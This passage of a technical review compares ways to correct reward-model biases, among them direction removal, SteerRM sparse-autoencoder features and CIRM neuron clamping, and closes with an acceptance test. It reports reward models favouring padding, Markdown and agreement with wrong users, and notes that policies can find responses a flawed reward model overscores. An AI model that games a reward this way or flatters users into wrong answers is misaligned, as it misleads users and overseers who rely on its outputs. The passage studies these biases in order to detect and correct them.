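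The reward models also penalised answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this phrase to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After the correction, the penalty was within four points of zero for every model, but the models' preference for a direct correct answer over a hedged one also weakened. On mathematics questions that the Skywork Llama model ranked correctly, it preferred the direct answer every time before the correction and 60% of the time afterwards.

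Position bias was harder to correct consistently. "Position" here means where the correct option appears in the prompt's list of choices, not the order of the two responses. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across four positions fell from 28 points to 4 for DeBERTa but stayed at about 8 for the Skywork Llama model.

The method largely failed to correct sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong answer to questions that the reward models otherwise got right, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this in many tests, but usually also reduced agreement with users who were right. On mathematics questions that the AllenAI model had got wrong, it chose the right answer when the user suggested it 96% of the time before the removal and 28% after. On questions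 it had got right, the rate at which it switched to a user's wrong answer rose from 76% to 89%.

Fein and colleagues also include sensitivity to model style among the biases that are hard to correct linearly. They measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under the median of nine others, then correlated this with reward. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.37 between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and the measure for Qwen2.5 7B. A linear classifier could detect model style from the reward models' internal states, and removing one direction did not consistently prevent this. A simple correction is therefore unlikely to work, though a failed attempt to correct the rewards would be more direct evidence.

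On RewardBench 2, average accuracy was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% after correcting for length, position or uncertainty. Fein and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell by less than five points, which is a generous limit. The length correction raised the AllenAI model's correlation between length and reward on this benchmark from 0.37 to 0.44. A correction that reduces a penalty on padded mathematics answers can therefore increase the reward for long answers elsewhere.

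For best-of-64 selection on open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built new directions from the longest and shortest responses to a separate set of prompts. The average size of the length correlation within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In a similar test on mathematics, 62.8% of the selected answers were correct, compared with 62.1% without correction and 61.2% with calibration. Nearly all the improvement came from DeBERTa. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points because their length correlations within each question were already small.

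### Suppress formatting features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as the presence of Markdown bold markers. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reuse autoencoders that other researchers trained on the underlying language models. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and chose the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the Markdown. During scoring, SteerRM sets those features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest.

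Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The Tulu 3 reward model, which the table compares with two variants of the method, gained the most on Hard.

| Tulu 3 reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 66.5 |
| SteerRM | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 68.1 |
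| SteerRM with features chosen on a Skywork model | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 60.0 |
| Average Markdown difference subtracted | 53.9 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 49.0 |

SteerRM leaves a 42-point gap in accuracy between Easy and Hard, partly because it targets only Markdown, while RM-Bench also varies length. Using features chosen on the Skywork model raised accuracy on Hard much more but lowered it on Normal by ten points, so it must also have removed information about quality.

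For the last row, Sun and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations for Markdown and plain responses and subtracted it from every response's activations. Accuracy collapsed, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features, but the comparison doesn't establish this. Subtracting the same vector from both responses in the final layer would leave the reward gap unchanged. In earlier layers, it distorts plain responses, which have no Markdown to remove. Fein and colleagues' method removes an amount that depends on each response, and it works without sparse features.

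Rebuilding the activations also changed rewards by 0.65 to 1.14 on average in the layers that SteerRM uses, even with every feature left in place. A developer should therefore include a control that rebuilds the activations without suppressing anything.

### Hold neurons at a constant value

The method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, called CIRM, targets five features at once: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It finds the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each feature on 500 RewardBench examples, and replaces those activations with their medians. Each of these neurons then has the same value for both responses in a pair.

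The experiments used two reward models, the 2-billion-parameter GRM and the larger FsfairX, which is built on Llama 3. CIRM held 1.7% of neurons constant in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, with the fixed length penalty and the calibration method of Huang and colleagues for comparison.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GRM* | | | | |
| No correction | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
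| Fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| Calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| *FsfairX* | | | | |
| No correction | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The paper presents CIRM as a way to reduce bias without losing accuracy on bias-aligned pairs. CIRM preserves that accuracy but shows little sign of debiasing on this benchmark, especially for FsfairX. Calibration has a far larger effect and leaves FsfairX with a strong bias towards shorter, plainer text. This overcorrection is hard to explain by longer answers being better, because right and wrong answers in RM-Bench come in the same three styles. Pooling scores across prompts may be the cause. The fixed penalty did at least as well overall as the more elaborate methods,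 so a new method should be compared with it too.

### What a correction can repair

In the simple model of RM-Bench, where q is the reward gap at equal style and s is the bonus for richer style, a perfect correction sets s to zero. Accuracy on all three splits then equals the Normal accuracy, which is about 76% for FsfairX. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scores 95% on Normal. Subtracting a bias can't bring FsfairX to that level, because FsfairX would have to detect errors that it now misses.

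Training can change q as well as s. If length no longer explains a preference, the residual stays large and can push the model to learn more about quality. A training-time method should therefore either improve accuracy on matched pairs or remove the bias with fewer side effects than a low-compute correction made after training.

With the fifteen-part target used in Patterning, the reweighting method of Wang and colleagues, the changes on Easy, Normal and Hard were within a point of those that SteerRM produced in the Tulu model without any training. We can't tell from this which method is better, because the starting models differ and SteerRM's figures are its best of six. But a ten-point gain on Hard is not enough to justify retraining, since SteerRM made a similar gain without it.

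### The acceptance test

A developer can use the same test for a retrained model and for one corrected after training. Each time, the developer should compare the corrected model with the original and with a simple baseline such as the fixed penalty.

The developer first measures accuracy separately on bias-aligned, style-matched and bias-conflicting pairs. If accuracy on conflicting pairs doesn't rise, the correction probably hasn't reduced the bias. If accuracy on matched pairs falls, the correction has removed information about quality, as the borrowed features did in the Tulu model. Held-out accuracy combines these groups, so their changes can cancel. Calibration lowered FsfairX's accuracy by 29 points on Easy and raised it by 30 on Hard, yet overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. A good correction can even lower held-out accuracy if most of the pairs are bias-aligned.

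On pairs with controlled styles, if a model is more accurate on conflicting pairs than on aligned ones, the correction has probably gone too far and reversed the bias. A developer who looked only at Hard would see FsfairX's 80.1% as a success. Held-out accuracy can also miss a reversal, because the model may get about as many pairs wrong as before, but different ones. In ordinary preference data, comparing accuracy on conflicting and aligned pairs is less conclusive because the conflicting pairs may have larger differences in quality. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a wrong answer with concise and padded versions of the same correct one.

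**Accuracy by domain.** A correction can work on average and still greatly reduce accuracy on one kind of task. Patterning's simpler target lowered Easy accuracy on harmless requests by 44 points, while overall RM-Bench accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Drops in small domains are easy to miss. If safety questions make up 5% of the held-out pairs, a 40-point drop on them lowers total accuracy by two points. Opposite biases in two domains can also cancel in the overall results, so the developer should repeat the first two checks within each domain.

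After a correction for length, the reward model may rely instead on a feature that the correction did not target but that predicts the labels equally well, leaving held-out accuracy unchanged. The developer can check for this by scoring pairs of responses with the corrected model and counting how often the higher-scoring response has more bold text, exclamation marks or agreement with the user.

These counts don't always predict what a policy will learn. In the CIRM experiments, GRM's preferred response had more exclamation marks in 68% of the pairs that differed in this feature, and the fixed length penalty lowered this to 59%. But a Gemma policy trained on the penalised model's choices averaged 0.66 exclamation marks per answer, compared with 0.50 for a policy trained on the original model's choices. These averages come from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, so the difference may be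 noise. Still, the developer should count the same features in the policy's outputs.

Held-out pairs mostly contain responses from other models, so they may not include the unusual responses that a policy can find and the reward model scores too highly. The developer can start testing for these with best-of-n selection, which takes less compute than training a policy. This test measures the correlation between length and score within each prompt's candidates and, where the task allows it, checks whether the selected answers are correct. The developer then trains a policy on the corrected reward and compares its answers with those of the starting model and of a policy trained on the uncorrected reward.

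Held-out accuracy is a poor substitute for this step. Shen and colleagues' main expert was barely more accurate than an ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with it produced answers that grew much less in length during training. In the CIRM experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 96.6% on RewardBench, and the Llama policy trained on its choices had a length-controlled win rate of 40.6%. Calibrated FsfairX scored lower on RewardBench, at 90.1%, but the Llama policy trained on its choices had a higher win rate, at 43.1%.

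The developer should also report the ordinary win rate, since a length-controlled one can rise mainly because answers get shorter, as with RRM. For the Llama policy trained with FsfairX, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 43.1% but lowered the ordinary one from 49.7% to 47.1%. Training Gemma on calibrated rewards shortened its average MT-Bench answer from 1,323 characters to 1,289. A reward model that makes answers shorter than the starting model's may be penalising useful detail. The judges in these experiments were language models with biases of their own, so people should also compare a sample of the answers.
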